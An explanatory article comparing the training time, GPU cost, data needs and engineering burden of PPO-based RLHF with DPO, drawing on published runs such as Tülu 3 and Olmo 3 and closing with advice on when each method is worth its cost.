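Ivison and colleagues report that DPO took 9 hours to train a 13-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. PPO took three days and its reward model roughly 10 hours more, which together is about nine times as long. PPO took longer even though it went through its data only once, while DPO went through its data three times. By the count above, PPO and its reward model needed about two thirds as much arithmetic as DPO, if the answers were of similar length.

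The ratio of nine is rough. PPO ran on a pod of 256 TPUs (Google's AI chips), but the paper doesn't specify whether DPO used a pod of 256 or 128. If it used 128, the ratio in chip-hours would be closer to eighteen. Training the reward model also took longer than DPO despite needing about a quarter of the arithmetic, so the runs probably differed in hardware or in how well the software used it.

Generating answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time. To speed up generation, Ivison and colleagues had the policy answer 512 prompts at once instead of 64, while still updating it on 64 answers at a time. The later updates in each batch therefore used answers from a slightly outdated policy. This made training unstable until they recomputed the probabilities and value estimates with the latest models before each update.

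| Prompts per batch | Answers per prompt | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

With the 12-hour setting, PPO and its reward model would take about 22 hours, less than two and a half times as long as DPO. But DPO scored 61.0 on the same data, so the fastest version of PPO was only slightly ahead, and the difference could be noise.

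### What faster generation has changed

Later software reduced the share of time spent on generation. When Hu and colleagues profiled PPO on Llama 2 7B, generation took 80% of the time. They then moved it to separate GPUs running vLLM, a fast text-generation program. A training step on 1,024 prompts took 471 seconds, of which generation took 263, or 56%. With a 70-billion-parameter model, generation took 50%. Training was 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as with a carefully tuned version of DeepSpeed-Chat, an older library. When generation takes 56% of the time, eliminating it entirely would make PPO only 2.3 times as fast.

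Generation still takes most of the time in many systems. *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts its share above 68%, and *BatchGen* (2026) at 60% to 80%. A few very long answers cause much of the delay, because the other GPUs sit idle until the last answer is finished. In *BatchGen*'s measurements, the final eight or fewer answers, each over 40,000 tokens, accounted for 30% to 80% of generation time.

Newer systems reduce this waiting by overlapping answer generation with other steps. *OPPO* (2025) passes each answer to the reward model while the policy is still generating it, and postpones very long answers to a later step. Together, these changes made PPO up to 2.8 times as fast. DeepSeek now lets generation continue across policy updates in nearly all its reinforcement learning tasks, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

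Dropping the value model may save little time. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports 14.1 minutes per batch for PPO and 12.9 for GRPO, which has no value model, a saving of 9%. Simply fine-tuning on newly generated answers took 11.8 minutes, so most of the time PPO and GRPO took came from training online at all.

Direct comparisons don't yet show the compute gap between PPO and DPO closing. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which predates most of these improvements, reported 730 GPU-hours for PPO and 65 for offline methods that use about as much compute as DPO, a ratio of 11. In the later Tülu 3 trial, PPO scored slightly below DPO and took about 14 times as much machine time, running for about 28 hours on two machines while DPO ran for about 4 hours on one. Neither trial used the fastest current software,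 so a well-engineered PPO run today might need only a few times as much compute as DPO for answers of ordinary length.

### Costs of released models

The training times published for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 give the following GPU-hours for one run of each stage, all on Nvidia H100s:

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 192 | 80 | 520 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 3,200 | 1,216 | 2,880 |
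| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 9,216 | At most 1,152 | About 27,000 |

Ettinger and colleagues price an H100 at $2 an hour. At that rate, DPO cost $160 for Tülu 3 8B and no more than about $2,300 for Olmo 3 Think 32B, compared with $54,000 for Olmo's first reinforcement learning run. Three more weeks of that run, on 224 GPUs, cost another $226,000. The 32B model, including pretraining, cost about $2.75 million before that extension.

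These reinforcement learning stages used programs or a judge model for their rewards, so their figures aren't estimates for reward-model RLHF. A learned reward model would also have to be trained, which took 72 GPU-hours for Tülu 3 8B, and would add a forward pass for each answer. The large gap for Olmo 3 comes mainly from long answers. Its reasoning models generated more than 10,000 tokens per answer on average, and generation used about five times as much compute as training for the 32B model and about fourteen times as much for the 7B model.

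Ettinger and colleagues also more than tripled generation speed, from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second in a test on two machines. The largest gain came from updating the policy's weights without stopping the answers in progress. A 7B run that had taken about 15 days now took 6. For reasoning models, however, longer answers have offset much of the gain from faster software.

Training on answers can take longer than generating them. In the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3 405B, generation took about 550 seconds per step on 16 GPUs, and training took about 1,500 seconds on 240 GPUs.

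### Data

A set of preference pairs costs the same whichever method uses it, but reward-model RLHF can extend its use, because the reward model can also score answers to unlabelled prompts. Ivison and colleagues did this with extra prompts from public chat logs. Prompts chosen to resemble the test improved maths results, but extra prompts did little or nothing for overall performance. Reusing a reward model is therefore most valuable when a developer wants to improve one skill and has plenty of prompts for it.

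A reward model can also become outdated as the policy changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a way to keep training it on the policy's latest answers. On four A100s, this took 29 hours and 62 GB of peak memory, compared with 26 hours and 50 GB for GRPO with a fixed reward model.

DPO's training time doesn't include the work of making the preference pairs. A typical pair in Tülu 3 required four answers and 16 ratings. The choice of judge made little difference to the results. With 10,000 prompts, DPO models averaged 57.3 when GPT-4o supplied the ratings and 56.9 when the cheaper GPT-4o mini did. Delta learning needs no judge, and for Olmo 3 Think it required only two answers to each of 200,000 prompts.

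Iterative DPO brings back the work of generating and labelling answers. One round on 60,000 prompts requires at least 120,000 new answers, twice as many as a PPO run that generates one answer per prompt. Choosing the best and worst of five answers per prompt would require 300,000.

Still, iterative DPO is easier to run than PPO. The policy can generate all the answers for a round at once, using software built only for generation, and a reward model can score them afterwards. Training starts after scoring, so the models never have to share memory or exchange weights during a training step. Online DPO loses most of this advantage because it needs new answers for every batch.

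### Engineering

DPO can run on much the same software as SFT, with two answers per prompt and a second set of probabilities. PPO has to coordinate four models and a text generator. For a 7-billion-parameter policy on 16 GPUs, Hu and colleagues gave four GPUs each to the policy, the value model and generation, and two each to the reference and reward models. After every update, the system must copy the new weights to the generator. At 405 billion parameters, the Tülu 3 developers had communication failures between GPUs that needed close monitoring, especially during reinforcement learning.

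PPO also has more settings to tune. Ivison and colleagues searched over beta and the learning rate for DPO. For PPO, they tried different KL penalties, batch sizes, numbers of answers per prompt and numbers of passes through the data. In their PPO runs, training for more than one pass sometimes made the model collapse. Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO is sensitive to its settings too. But each DPO attempt takes less machine time. At the Tülu 3 trial's rates, trying nine DPO settings would take 36 machine-hours, while one PPO run took 56.

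### When the cheaper method is the better buy

DPO is the sensible choice for a team that already has preference pairs but no reinforcement learning system. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO performed slightly better than DPO but took about nine times as long to train, and better preference pairs often improved results more than switching to PPO did. A team with money left after DPO should probably spend it on data and on tuning beta and the learning rate.

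The case for DPO is weaker when a team already runs reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because it has done most of the engineering and adding a reward model takes modest extra work. The difference in computing cost may not matter much either. If the machines in the Tülu 3 trial had eight GPUs each, DPO cost about $64 and PPO about $900, excluding the reward model. For a small model that many people will use, even a slight improvement could justify the difference. During development, when a team may need dozens of runs, or with a much larger model, PPO would need to produce a clearer gain to justify its cost.
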